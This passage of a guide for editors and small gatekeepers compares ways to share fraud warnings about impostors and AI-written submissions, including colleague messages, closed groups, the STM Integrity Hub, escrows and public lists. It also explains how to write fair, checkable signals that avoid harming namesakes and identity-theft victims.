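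A reader who finds a mistake in MISP can propose a correction, which the original author may accept or reject, or publish their own analysis linked to the original. The linked analysis is important when an author won't admit an error, because it stays next to the accusation and doesn't need the author's consent.

### Lists of harmless indicators

Some indicators repeatedly cause false alarms. For instance, an infected computer may contact Google's public DNS server at 8.8.8.8, and an analyst may copy that address into a report along with the attacker's. Anyone who blocks every address in the report also blocks a service that millions of people use.

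MISP uses "warninglists" of well-known, mostly harmless values to reduce false alarms. Its lookup tool loads 120 of these lists, with about 2.5 million entries, including the address ranges of cloud companies, the most popular websites and common contact emails such as those that begin with "abuse@". A search for 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS server, finds it on two lists. When someone tries to add a listed value, MISP can reject it, or save it for reference but keep it out of automatic detection.

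CIRCL's *Warning Lists* calls a match "a reason to review". It does not prove that the value is harmless, because attackers use Google's services too. The lack of a match proves nothing either, because the right list may be missing or out of date.

Gatekeepers could build a much smaller version in an afternoon. It might include free email providers, popular résumé templates, stock phrases that both chatbots and nervous beginners use, and the internet addresses of universities and mobile networks. They could add an entry after each false alarm. The list would protect honest applicants even if the group never shared a warning, because each editor could check their own suspicions against it.

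### Does the sharing work?

To find out whether shared warnings help, researchers would have to compare firms that received them with similar firms that did not. Deri and Fusco's network measurements do not include that comparison, but they suggest that a warning from one network can be useful to another. They also suggest that a group that judges itself by the number of warnings it sends will overestimate its usefulness, since most entries on the extra lists were irrelevant to the networks studied.

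AI may also shorten the useful life of a warning. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks. In a June 2026 case, an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products and look for new ways to avoid detection. Code that changes until no product recognises it will also escape a shared list of known code. In a February case, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Those victims could have protected themselves without a warning.

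Another weakness is that some members receive warnings but send none. The *Membership Agreement* of IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, commits members to "participate in good faith", which is hard to measure. FS-ISAC considers how much a person has shared when it picks members for its threat committees, so contributors gain some influence. A silent member does the others little harm, since reading a warning doesn't use it up. But when many members are silent, the warnings cover only what a few firms see, and each extra reader is another person who could leak them.

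### Lantern, a precedent that concerns people's accounts

Most ISAC warnings are about domains, addresses and malicious code. Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, also covers people's accounts, so it is a closer model for gatekeepers. It lets technology companies warn each other about child sexual exploitation. Offenders often meet a child on one service and continue on another, so the second company sees only part of what happened.

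Lantern's central rule is that a signal is a reason to investigate. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, a company must manually review a case before uploading a signal, and the signal must concern a violation of that company's own rules on child exploitation. A company that receives a signal investigates on its own service and acts only if it finds a violation of its own policies. Lantern cannot close accounts automatically.

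In one case Meta shared signals about an adult who was producing and distributing abuse material. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases, closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities. The payments alone would have been hard to recognise as related to abuse. Block could investigate the signals because it had its own payment records. An editor who receives a warning about a freelancer may have only a pitch and an email address. Reviewing these again adds no evidence, so the editor first has to get some, for example by calling a source named in the pitch.

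According to Lantern's results for 2025, companies shared 983,602 signals and reported action against 31,504 accounts (31,485 elsewhere in the same document), 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. Only 6,941 signals, or 0.7%, contained account information. The rest were mostly web addresses and digital fingerprints of known images and videos, which don't accuse a particular person in the same way.

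The number of accounts fell sharply from 2024, when it was about 100,000 according to Tech Coalition's *Annual Report 2024*. Tech Coalition warns that yearly changes partly reflect how companies handle signals and count results. It also reports a decline in signals with account information, and plans to favor recent events because companies have often already dealt with older ones. The totals come from voluntary reports by 26 companies. They exclude accounts that the sender had already acted on, but they can't show how many the receiver would have found anyway.

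In 2025, the number of companies that met the Tech Coalition's standard for regular engagement rose from 12 to 23, out of 31 enrolled. Only 15 shared any signals, but 21 reported what they had done with the signals they received. These reports also help, because without them a sender can't learn that its warnings are old or wrong.

The Lantern figures don't include accounts closed by mistake or restored on appeal. Companies removed 44,210 signals from Lantern during the year, 453 of them with account information. Some removals will have followed the normal schedule for deleting old data and others may have corrected errors, but the total doesn't separate them. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each removed signal, which protects the people concerned but prevents anyone from working out later how often the signals were wrong. A group could protect people's privacy and still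 track errors by recording the reason for each removal without the name.

Before the launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned BSR, a consultancy, to assess the human-rights risks, including those to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. The assessment led to safeguards such as the manual reviews. In 2025 BSR also reviewed the addition of financial companies, starting from the principle that people need financial services to take part in economic life. It recommended, among other things, admitting only companies that would carefully assess appeals and government requests for data. The Tech Coalition paid for these reviews and chose their subjects, which limits their independence, but few sharing groups have had even that much outside scrutiny.

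A critic can fairly object that a person whose account is closed at one company after a tip from another has no single place to complain, since each company can say it made its own decision. Email list operators gave the same answer, though it is stronger for Lantern because its members must investigate. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on what is at stake. Many people would accept some wrongly closed accounts to protect children from abuse, but far fewer would accept the same error rate to protect a magazine from a fake columnist.

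### What ten volunteers can copy

Several of these habits take little effort. Ten volunteers can pin a default label in their chat, report only what they saw themselves, rate the source separately from the evidence, put an expiry date on each entry and tell the sender what came of a warning. They can remove people's access the day they leave. They can also copy Lantern's procedure for suspects who are minors, in which the sender takes extra care to confirm the facts and may send the signal only to the company directly concerned. Editors could do the same for any accusation that would be especially damaging if wrong.

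A shared spreadsheet with a few fixed columns would be enough for a small group, provided someone controls who can open it. The group doesn't need MISP, the threat-sharing software, which is free but requires someone to run a server. MISP also supports more than 60 labelling systems, one with about 2,000 labels, and its own guide warns that beginners can feel overwhelmed.

Checking every report before it goes out is harder. If each of ten members reported two cases a month and a second member spent an hour checking each, the group would need twenty hours a month, or two hours per person. Volunteers could manage that in a quiet month, but not during a wave of fake submissions, when warnings are most urgent. They also could not do all the work of staff who vet new members, run yearly training, keep automated feeds working and answer legal demands for data. Even for its software, Lantern relies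 on a donation from Meta. A group that wants that work done would have to raise money or join a larger organisation, and until then it should share fewer warnings, with a named colleague responsible for each one.

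## Choosing a channel: a colleague, a closed group, a hub, an escrow or a public list

A group that cannot check every report can limit the harm from mistaken ones by sending reports to fewer people. An editor who wrongly accuses a writer to one colleague can correct the mistake with one message, but once other sites have copied a name from a public page, nobody can recall it. But a narrow channel may not include the person who needs the warning.

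### A colleague

The simplest channel is a private message from one gatekeeper to another who might know something. Editors of scholarly journals have written rules for this from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose publisher members produce more than 14,500 journals. *Sharing of Information Among Editors-in-Chief Regarding Possible Misconduct*, which Yentis wrote with COPE's council, set out the rules in March 2015. They followed several misconduct scandals, including those of the anaesthetists Joachim Boldt and Yoshitaka Fujii, in which editors who shared information wrote joint letters that helped settle the cases. The 2015 text appears to be current, since COPE still labels it version 1 and its later edits, up to February 2024, dealt with layout, file corrections and citation details.

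Under these rules, an editor first makes inquiries alone and asks the author for an explanation. The editor may go to other editors only if the author does not reply, replies inadequately, or seems to have involved more than one journal. Even then, the editor should contact only people likely to have relevant information, send them as little as possible, and stick to facts. Yentis also recommends stating that the message is not a judgment of wrongdoing and that the recipient may know something that clears the author. The editor should mark the message confidential, and recipients need permission to forward it.

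The invitation to clear the author is the part small magazines are most likely to leave out. An editor who asks "have you had trouble with this person?" will hear only about trouble. Edwards, the Mississippi opinion editor, became suspicious when an invoice arrived under another name. Some honest freelancers bill through a company or a spouse, and another editor who had paid the same writer might have known whether that was the explanation.

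Asking the author first warns an operator that the editor is suspicious, and the operator may drop the name and come back under another. But the new name cannot claim the old one's published articles, and an honest writer gets a chance to settle the matter with one reply. Furedi followed COPE's sequence, perhaps without knowing it, when he questioned Blanchard before going to Press Gazette.

COPE's rules are weaker on telling the person concerned. COPE said in a 2014 discussion document that journals should inform authors when they will share information with other editors. Its 2015 rules require only a general notice in the journal's instructions to authors, so two editors can discuss a writer who never finds out. A magazine that uses this channel could follow the 2014 version and tell the writer, at least once the inquiry is over.

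Messaging a colleague takes a few minutes, and the persona's résumé often shows whom to write to. Edwards found the other editor through a company on his writer's résumé, and a reply before publication would have exposed the fraud at once. This method fails when nobody can guess who has the missing fact, as was the case outside Wired in the summer of 2025. It also leaves no record, so a colleague may remember the suspicion and forget that it turned out to be wrong. Yentis lists undue exposure and unwarranted rejection among the risks, and notes that accused authors often allege defamation. Still, almost any gatekeeper can use this channel, and most should try it first.

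### A closed group

In a vetted mailing list or chat, a member can ask everyone at once without knowing who has the answer. Small employers in the cryptocurrency industry have a strong reason to do this. The North Korean government sends skilled programmers abroad to win remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, and takes their salaries. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's advice to employers, cites an estimate of $800 million a year for the scheme. Some of these workers also steal data or extort the employer after it fires them.

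Nobody knows how common North Korean IT workers are among job applicants. Gerut (2025), in *Thousands of North Korean IT workers have infiltrated the Fortune 500*, reported that Harrison Leggio, founder of the small crypto company g8keep, guessed that North Koreans send about 95% of the résumés he receives. Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*, reported that the startup Endorsed found such patterns in half of remote IT applications. Leggio's figure is one founder's impression, from the industry these workers like best, and a fraud pattern in an application does not prove who sent it. Even so, both figures are far above anything a magazine is likely to see.

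For years, companies that had hired such workers kept quiet for fear of publicity or legal trouble, as CoinDesk (2024) found when it used payment records to trace the workers to their employers. A closed group lets such a company report without telling the public. SEAL-ISAC, a center for crypto firms run by the nonprofit Security Alliance, has a feed for this purpose. Ryan Wegner, its director of intelligence, says firms apply to join and then share documents, identifiers and known links to North Korea. Other members can search the database with details from a job application or a payment. Wegner warns that no single detail is likely to be conclusive, and advises combining several to reduce false positives.

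A name is one of the worst details to search by, because it often belongs to a victim. Gerut (2025) reports that an Arizona woman used 60 stolen identities to help North Korean workers get jobs at 300 companies. Listing those names would have put 60 uninvolved Americans on a list of suspected North Korean agents. The Hacker News (2026) describes a newer method, in which operatives apply through the real LinkedIn accounts of the people they impersonate, some with verified workplace emails. Laptop delivery addresses, bank details and reused portfolio material are better indicators. Welling and colleagues recommend watching for these because dismissed workers often reapply under new identities.

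Suspicion can also begin with a person's appearance. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms*, under the heading "Right names, wrong faces", one employer said the first hint had been names such as Steven Smith and Jeremy Pierce on the résumés. An American whose Korean parents named him Steven, or whom a family called Smith adopted, would raise the same suspicion. A closed group makes this worse if members record their hunches, because the next employer sees the database entry but not the hunch behind it. Welling and colleagues advise employers to apply the same fraud checks to every applicant and never to single people out by accent or surname.

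Leggio does apply one simple test to everyone. Before any interview, he asks the candidate to say something negative about Kim Jong Un, which North Koreans can face serious punishment for doing. The first person he asked began cursing and later blocked him on social media. Other founders he knows now ask the same question. But an honest candidate may refuse such a strange request, and a refusal is no evidence of who they are. A founder can decide for himself what to make of a refusal, but passing it to other companies as evidence would be reckless.

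No wrongful accusation by one of these employer groups seems to have become public, but that is little reassurance because rejected applicants cannot know that the companies share a database. A closed group costs little money, but someone has to vet newcomers, remove people who leave and challenge weak entries. It suits gatekeepers who keep meeting the same operators and can agree on what counts as evidence, such as employers in one industry or the opinion editors of one region. It works less well as it grows, because each new member who may contribute useful information may also leak a name.

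### A hub

A hub is a central service that compares what its members receive and alerts those whose submissions match. The largest in publishing is the Integrity Hub, launched in 2022 by STM, the international association of scientific, technical and medical publishers. It looks mainly for paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research papers to people who need publications.

In September 2025, STM (2025) reported that more than 35 publishers used the Hub, which screened 125,000 papers a month and intercepted about 1,000 suspected paper-mill submissions. In June 2026, STM (2026) reported more than 50 publishers and 200,000 papers a month, but still about 1,000 interceptions. The share of papers intercepted therefore appears to have fallen from 0.8% to 0.5%. The fall may not be real, because the June document still dates its data to September 2025, and AIP Publishing, which joined the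 Hub, describes the number intercepted as an estimate by the participating publishers.

The Hub's most distinctive check finds papers that someone has sent to two journals at once. Journals forbid this, so honest scientists seldom do it, while a paper mill gains by trying several journals at the same time. RUP's *Duplicate Submissions*, a staff guide from Rockefeller University Press, explains each step:

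1. When a paper arrives, the publisher's software sends its details to the Hub, which keeps them until the journal accepts or rejects the paper or the author withdraws it.
2. The Hub compares the new paper with all the others still under consideration. If two match, it alerts both publishers and shows how closely the abstracts and author lists agree.
3. RUP's staff put the paper on hold and ask the other publisher whether it has already rejected its copy, and when.
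4. If the other publisher rejected the paper before RUP received it, the alert was a false positive and the paper goes ahead. If both journals are still considering it, RUP withdraws the paper and tells the author why.

Staff can also mark a paper as a suspected paper-mill product. According to RUP, STM can see that mark, but the other publisher sees only that RUP has confirmed the duplicate. The other publisher therefore gets a fact it can check, without RUP's opinion of the authors. Other sharing groups could copy this arrangement, though STM still holds a record of suspicions that the authors don't know about.

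An honest author can set off an alert. A reader gave an example in a comment on an article by Joris van Rossum, the Hub's product director. A journal reviews a paper harshly and invites a revision, but the author submits it elsewhere instead while the first editor still lists it as active. The reader suggested that editors ask authors at once whether they intend to revise, and that people on any "offenders list" be told and allowed to disagree. The reply dealt only with duplicates, explaining that the Hub removes a paper from the comparison once a journal has decided on it.

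The second request matters more for the Hub's watch list of fake domains and email addresses, which research-integrity specialists at different publishers build together. A duplicate alert expires when a journal makes its decision, and the author usually learns the reason for a rejection. It is unclear whether a watch-list entry expires, whether the people affected learn the reason for it, or how an honest researcher with an address at a listed domain would find out or object. Emilia Arturo, who wrote up a session at a 2024 meeting of science editors, reported that speakers from the project told several people they would keep the signs of paper-mill activity secret from authors, and even from the tools' users, so that paper mills could not evade detection.

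STM does not appear to have published an error rate for the Hub. The closest figure, which Arturo also reported, comes from the nonprofit publisher PLOS. In four and a half months PLOS received 209 duplicate alerts. Its staff investigated them, set aside the false positives and rejected 150 papers, and no author successfully appealed. Some or all of the other 59 alerts were false, so the false share was at most 28%. Most of the mistakes only delayed authors, because PLOS checked before it acted. Of the papers flagged by the tool that looks for signs of paper mills, PLOS rejected 75%, published 4% and was still monitoring 20%. Those numbers are a weaker measure of accuracy, since a journal may reject a flagged paper for ordinary reasons or because of the flag. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report on how publishers protect research integrity, describes false positives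 as still "an area for further development".

Each publisher decides for itself what to do about an alert, partly because competition law limits what rival publishers may agree on. Leaving the decision to each publisher protects authors only if publishers investigate as PLOS and RUP do. A small journal with no integrity staff might reject whatever the Hub flags, and several people at the 2024 session doubted that smaller publishers could pay for the checks and follow them up.

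Fees and paperwork keep many small institutions out. STM charges by submission volume, requires a legal agreement, and has a committee review applicants who are not already STM members. A three-person magazine would probably not qualify, and would gain little if it did.

The method also works badly in other fields. Honest freelancers and job seekers approach several places at once, so a duplicate there is not a sign of fraud. Matching would still have caught the three near-identical pitches that The Tyee received under three names if they had gone to three newsrooms that pooled their text. AI weakens the method further, because a fraudster can have a model write a new version for each target. Van Rossum acknowledged that existing tools look for duplicated or manipulated material and largely miss newly fabricated data.

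### An escrow

Some gatekeepers have information but do not want to be the first to speak. Blanchard had embarrassed Wired, and the crypto firms had paid people they were forbidden to pay. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic propose a trusted intermediary who holds an allegation and passes it on only under conditions fixed in advance, such as when someone else makes an allegation against the same person. Their intended uses included reports of sexual harassment and whistleblowing.

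Callisto, an American nonprofit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor enters details that identify the attacker, and nothing further happens unless another survivor identifies the same person. Callisto then contacts the survivors about their options.

In an escrow for gatekeepers, an editor could send an intermediary an indicator, such as a payment account, with a short factual report. The intermediary would keep the report secret unless a second editor independently reported the same account, and would then put the two in touch to compare evidence. If no second report arrived within, say, a year, the intermediary would delete the first. No such service for editors or employers seems to exist yet, so a group would have to find and pay an intermediary.

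The intermediary can match reports without keeping a readable list. Software can turn each account number into a scrambled code, and two reports about the same account will produce the same code. But a thief could run millions of known email addresses through the same formula and see which codes match, so the intermediary has to mix in a secret key and store it separately. Because matching is exact, one changed letter in an address hides the connection. Names make poor indicators because two honest people can share one.

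An escrow protects honest people well when editors' errors are independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 honest freelancers and twelve magazines, about 215 would attract at least one mistaken report, but only about 23 would attract two or more. The escrow would never reveal the other 192 to anyone. This advantage shrinks if editors make the same mistake, for example by distrusting the same second-language phrasing, because two reports are then hardly better evidence than one.

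An escrow also withholds warnings about real fraud until a second member reports it. Suppose a persona approaches four members and each has a 30% chance of recognising the deception and reporting it. At least one member will report it in 76% of cases, but two or more will do so in only 35%. If Wired had filed a report on Blanchard in May 2025 and no other editor had, the report would have stayed sealed until Furedi became suspicious in August.

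One rumor can also produce two reports, and an operator could open two accounts to accuse a rival, so the intermediary has to know who its members are and accept only first-hand reports. An escrow is most useful to institutions that would otherwise say nothing. An editor who turned down a fake pitch doesn't need one, because they have little to hide and can write to a colleague straight away.

### A public list

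On January 9, 2026, Press Gazette published *Named* (Waugh, 2026), which lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had together appeared over 1,000 times in the British press. Marketing firms invent such people because newspapers that quote them often link to a client's website, and those links raise the site's position in search results. One supposed psychiatrist, attached to a site that sells sex toys, had appeared dozens of times.

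Press Gazette limited the list to cases where the expert did not seem to exist. It left out real people who claimed knowledge they lacked, although it had found many of them. That makes each entry a question of fact and avoids arguments about who counts as an expert. Press Gazette also tried to reach every brand on the list and invited anyone listed unfairly to get in touch. The article's address for reporting fake experts had an extra letter, though the page's footer gave the correct one for pointing out mistakes. A group that publishes names should send a test message to its own correction address.

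The narrow criterion does not remove the risk of error. The evidence that someone does not exist is mostly that they have no LinkedIn profile, no social media and no way to book their services. Some real people live that way, although few of them are quoted as experts in national newspapers. An AI-generated portrait strengthens the case, but a shy or vain professional might use one too. A brand may also have hired a marketing agency without knowing how it got its results. Waugh writes that several British businesses appear to have employed unscrupulous firms, so readers could blame a plumbing retailer for experts its contractor invented.

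Publicity worked here because listing the brands put pressure on the party that benefits. Brands want their own names in the newspapers and cannot change them every month. The invented experts are easy to replace, and Waugh reports that the organisations behind them change email addresses to avoid blocks. Publicity would not work the same way against most AI fraud, because an operator who, for example, writes fake essays for a fee does not need to keep the same name.

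Public lists carry more risk when the entries are people, as lists of suspected North Korean workers show. ZachXBT, a blockchain investigator, published one in August 2024. Security Alliance's *lazarus.group* now has profiles of more than 390 workers, personas and facilitators, which hiring teams can search by name, email address, account name or digital wallet. Each record links to its source, and Security Alliance welcomes corrections, which is more than most lists offer. But personas often use stolen names, so a real programmer whose name appears may lose the job before the employer reads the source. Open-source projects that publish their "denounced" contributors through Vouch run a similar risk.

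A public list costs more than the other channels if its maintainers do it properly, because every entry needs enough research to stand up to a complaint. Press Gazette has paid reporters to do that research. A public list can catch the same fake person approaching hundreds of journalists who don't know one another, which no private channel can do. A body with an editor, a budget and a working way to correct mistakes can run one, but ten volunteers with a shared document should not.

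### Picking the least exposed channel that would have worked

| Channel | Who sees the accusation | Cost | What it catches | How it goes wrong | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | One or two people | Minutes | Personas whose past contacts the editor can guess | Leaves no record; misses facts held by strangers | Almost everyone, as a first step |
| Closed group | All members, or those who search | Someone to vet members and entries | The same operator returning within one field | Spreads hunches; lists victims of identity theft | Small employers or editors in one field |
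| Hub | Usually the two institutions whose submissions match, and the hub's staff | Fees, a legal agreement, staff to investigate | Identical or reused material | Flags honest overlaps; misses fresh AI text | Publishers with many submissions |
| Escrow | Nobody but the intermediary until a second report arrives | A trusted intermediary and secure software | Repeat deception that victims are ashamed to report | Stays silent after one report; counts a rumor twice | Institutions that fear going first |
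| Public list | Everyone, permanently | Research and corrections for each entry | Personas that approach hundreds of strangers | Harms namesakes and clients; copies outlive corrections | Bodies with professional staff |

Exposure depends on how many people will connect a name with a suspicion, and a channel's membership is a poor guide to that number. A hub with 50 publishers may send an alert to only two of them, while a message in a chat of 30 editors reaches all 30.

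A group can choose a channel by reviewing a past case. It should work out who needed the warning and by when, then pick the channel that would have reached them in time while revealing the name to the fewest people. For Edwards, a message to one of the writer's claimed clients would have been enough. Blanchard's next targets were editors whom Wired could not have identified, so it could not have warned them through a colleague, and an escrow would have opened too late. A closed group of features editors could have stopped Blanchard in May, if Wired was willing to tell it. Only the fake experts, who were approaching journalists all over Britain, needed a public list.

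The group should use the narrower channel unless a member can name someone only the wider one would reach.

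## Writing a signal and acting on one

In any of these channels, a receiver has only what the sender wrote. Two lines may be enough between colleagues who can phone each other. But an entry that a dozen people may consult months later needs fixed fields, because by then nobody may be able to fill in what is missing.

### What to put in the record

The example in this table is invented. An opinion editor has bought an essay from an unknown freelancer and then received the invoice.

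| Field | What the sender writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What happened, without conclusions | The invoice name did not match the byline. Both employers on the résumé deny knowing the writer. |
| Dates | When each thing happened | Pitch on October 12, 2026; invoice on November 3; employers' replies on November 5 and 9 |
| Observer | Who saw it first-hand | The opinion editor, who handled the pitch and the invoice |
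| Name | Whether it may belong to a victim | Withheld; a search found no real writer of that name |
| Indicators | Details that another gatekeeper can look up | The email address and the payment account |
| Checks | How the sender verified each item | Copied the account from the invoice; called the employers on numbers from their own websites and asked about both names |
| Question and answer | What the sender asked the person, and the reply | The writer said the invoice was in a spouse's name and did not answer the question about the employers |
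| Confidence | A rating for each claim | High that the résumé is false; low that the byline is false; no view on whether AI wrote the essay |
| Earlier signals | Warnings the observer had already read | None |
| Permitted readers | A Traffic Light Protocol label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Expiry | When the entry lapses unless someone adds new evidence | November 9, 2027 |

In a hurry, the same editor might have typed "AI scammer", which makes two accusations the editor cannot support. An odd invoice does not show that AI wrote the essay, and the magazine did receive the essay it was paying for.

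Another editor can check the longer entry by calling the same employers and comparing the payment account with their own records. If one employer later finds the writer in its files, the sender can strike that line and leave the rest. If the writer complains, the sender can defend the entry with the invoice and notes from two phone calls.

The longer entry is also fairer to the writer, who can answer a question about the name on an invoice with a marriage certificate, whereas someone an editor has called an AI scammer has to prove that they aren't one. AlgorithmWatch's *An AI slop farm stole my identity* is a journalist's account of being in that position after a content farm took their name and profile. The journalist asked Google how to prove it and got no answer. Berlin's data protection authority passed the journalist's complaint to its Bulgarian counterpart, and nothing more came of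 it.

### Evidence from weak to strong

Prose that seems machine-written is the weakest evidence of fraud. The Center for Genetics and Society carries the opening of an essay by an ecologist who was accused of passing off AI text as her own, though she finds writing painful and had read books on how to do it better. Even a correct guess that someone used AI is little evidence of fraud. In June 2026 the Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's opinion article, citing signs such as groups of three and short sentences in the style "It is not this. It is that". She agreed that she had written it with AI, but there was no fraud. Tobitt reports that she was a real professor writing about her own field and had given the software 40,000 words of her own material.

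A detector score is slightly better because a receiver can run the same text and compare results. In September 2026 the science writer Elise Cutts tested a pitch from an impostor posing as the journalist Caroline Williams, and Pangram rated it 100% AI (Cutts, 2026, *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*). Stanley Druckenmiller's column got the same score, so the score did not distinguish an impostor from someone writing under his own name. Wired's two detectors failed to flag Margaux Blanchard's article. Detectors also have known error rates, which a sender should look up before quoting a score.

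Untraceable sources are stronger evidence, but they mostly show a problem with the article, not that its author is an impostor. Blanchard's untraceable interviewees helped expose an invented author, but real authors also publish invented sources. Retraction Watch cites an estimate that one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed, the main medical research database, has fabricated references. In one such case, the journal found that the author had used AI to find sources and had not checked them. Peter Vandermeersch, former chief executive of the newspaper publisher Mediahuis Ireland, admitted publishing invented quotations after another journalist found unverifiable ones in 15 of his 53 blog posts. Checking sources can also miss an impostor. Real scientists answered emails from the false Caroline Williams, and the resulting article was accurate, although two of its quotations came from other writers'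 stories.

Failed identity checks bear directly on whether a person is who they claim to be. Undark, the science magazine, received a fluent pitch about low-scoring recruits in the Vietnam War and pressed the writer for a video call. She agreed only to a voice call. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the editors spoke to a young woman, perhaps a child, who did not know the material in her own pitch. That is strong evidence that she had not written it, but much weaker evidence that her name was false. A refusal to appear on video is also weaker evidence, since some honest people are shy or have a bad connection. Several failures of different kinds count for more than one, especially when the person has had a chance to explain. City AM's *From fake AI journalism to very real lives* traces the byline Joseph Wales to a man in Nairobi who used a false English-sounding name, stock photographs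 and fabricated résumés. Many honest writers use a pen name, so the résumés are the part worth reporting.

An admission is the strongest evidence, though only for what the person admitted. A New York Times reviewer confessed that an AI tool had put passages from a Guardian review into his draft, but he denied using AI in his earlier reviews, and the newspaper found no problems in those. A fair signal would name only that one review. The sender also has to know who is confessing. If the impostor had confessed by email while still signing as Caroline Williams, an editor who recorded "Williams admits it" would have damaged the victim's reputation. A missing admission proves little. *The age of impersonators and AI* (Looi, 2026) notes that the impostor still calls the affair a misunderstanding.

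### How often people label on a feeling

Open-source maintainers have left a public record of how they make such judgements. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests, which are proposed code changes, that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value material that AI produced quickly. The search looked for "slop" and similar terms in titles and labels and found 1,959 matches. The researchers read them and excluded 173, for example because "slop" meant something else in that project. A shared list copied from the raw matches would therefore have been wrong about one entry in eleven, even if the maintainers' judgements were all correct.

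The remaining 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts and appeared in 76 projects between July 2024 and July 2026. Seven disappeared from GitHub before the researchers could study them, which is a good reason for senders to save copies. The researchers then recorded why maintainers had labelled or closed the other 1,779:

- In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason. The researchers describe this as most of the requests, but it is about a quarter.
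- In 117 cases the only reason was that the request looked AI-generated.
- In 141 cases the author had broken the project's AI policy.
- In 42 cases the code failed to build, which anyone could confirm.
- In 7 cases an AI tool had left its signature in the code or the messages.

About 31% of the labels therefore came with no reason or only an impression. Without the two projects that supplied 42% of the requests, the figure falls to about 17%. A maintainer who gives no reason may still have a good one. Raskin and colleagues suggest that some were tired, followed a policy of not arguing, or had discussed the case in private. But another project that received such a label would have nothing to check.

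Only 4.1% of contributors protested in any way. The researchers take this as partial reassurance that maintainers weren't mislabelling inexperienced people. The reassurance is weak, because maintainers closed half of the rejected requests within about six hours, and a beginner turned away that quickly may leave without protesting. The typical labelled request changed two files, the same as in a large study from before AI coding tools.

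Labeling a request as slop is not the same as calling it fraudulent. In 13.9% of the cases, around 250 requests, the author had disclosed from the start that they used AI. A shared list that treated the slop label as a sign of deception would include those people even though they had been open.

AI policies also differ between projects, as they do between newspapers. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compared the rules of 67 open-source projects. Some prohibit AI contributions, others allow them if the contributor takes responsibility, and others have no special rule and judge only quality. One project in Raskin and colleagues' cases accepted AI code but required a person to write the description. "Broke the AI policy" could therefore mean only that someone used AI to write a description, so a sender who reports a broken rule should quote it.

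### Why a name is a dangerous indicator

On June 19, 2026, Science published an article about how the heartbeat affects the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, a British science journalist and author. Williams had not written it; an impostor had pitched it, dealt with the editors and sources only by email, and collected the fee. On August 24 the impostor emailed an editor at Nature an idea for another article on one of Williams's usual subjects. The pitch was plausible, but it named no researchers and linked to none of the studies it mentioned. Two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, became suspicious only after several rounds of emails.

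Brendan Maher, an editor at Nature, then told the real Williams about the impostor. Editors at other science magazines contacted her separately. She posted the impostor's emails on LinkedIn with the warning "EDITORS: THIS IS NOT ME!!!" An editor at Science saw the post, and on September 16 the magazine replaced the article with a statement about the impersonation.

Suppose Nature had instead added "Caroline Williams, fake freelancer" to a shared list in August. The impostor could have dropped the name the same day. The real Williams, who sells work to the same small group of editors, would have had her pitches ignored. Even a correct entry such as "someone is impersonating Caroline Williams" is risky, because a hurried reader may remember only the name and the word "impersonating".

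The name would not have helped to find the operator either. An impostor also posed as another science journalist, Linda Geddes. According to Looi, her investigation suggests that a handful of people, or even one person, are behind these cases. Searching for one journalist's name would not have found the other case, but searching for a shared payment account might have. Science had paid the impostor, so it may hold the best indicator in these cases.

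Retraction Watch's *‘Confusing and frankly, disturbing’* describes a paper that someone submitted in the name of a professor called Shaaban. The journal wrote in its retraction notice that his institution had confirmed he was not involved and that the impostor had used a suspicious email address. The notice separates the victim from the indicator of fraud, the email address, as a good signal should. Shaaban is still unhappy because he wants the paper removed altogether, and he has asked the journal to find out who paid its publication fee.

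An invented name can also belong to a real person. In August 2025 the Daily Mail published an article under the byline Anna Melton in which the writer confessed to taking cocaine at a child's birthday party. Cochrane (2026), in *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century*, reports that a real Anna Melton, a former journalist who now works in public relations, sued. Even if a gatekeeper finds no trace of a writer, a real person may have that name.

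Sometimes the newspaper itself puts the wrong name on a story. Cleveland.com published a story under a reporter's byline while she was on her honeymoon, and later called the byline an error.

This is why the record has a name field. If a real person has that name, the sender should contact them through an independent route before warning anyone else. If that person turns out to be a victim, they should decide whether to publish a warning, as Williams did. Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about literary scams, keeps a public "Impersonation List". *The Editor Impersonation Scam* (Strauss, 2026) describes one operator who played an editor at a major publisher, a literary agent and a second editor offering paid help, all to sell editing services to a single author. Someone who hears from a name on such a list knows to contact the real person, and has no reason to refuse to deal with that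 person.

A signal can also wrongly implicate people who benefit from a suspected fraud. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a series of plagiarised papers by nonexistent authors, apparently written to raise other researchers' citation counts. The researchers who gained most deny involvement and say they reported the papers themselves. They may be telling the truth, so a signal should list the papers but not those researchers.

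### What hashing an email address hides

Groups that don't want to circulate email addresses often hash them, turning each address into a scrambled code like those an escrow uses to match reports. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but a member can hash the address on a new pitch and check whether the code is on the group's list.

Before hashing, everyone has to write email addresses the same way, in lower case and without stray spaces. Gmail ignores dots and anything after a plus sign, so an operator can write one inbox in hundreds of ways, each with a different code. The group should remove those variations too.

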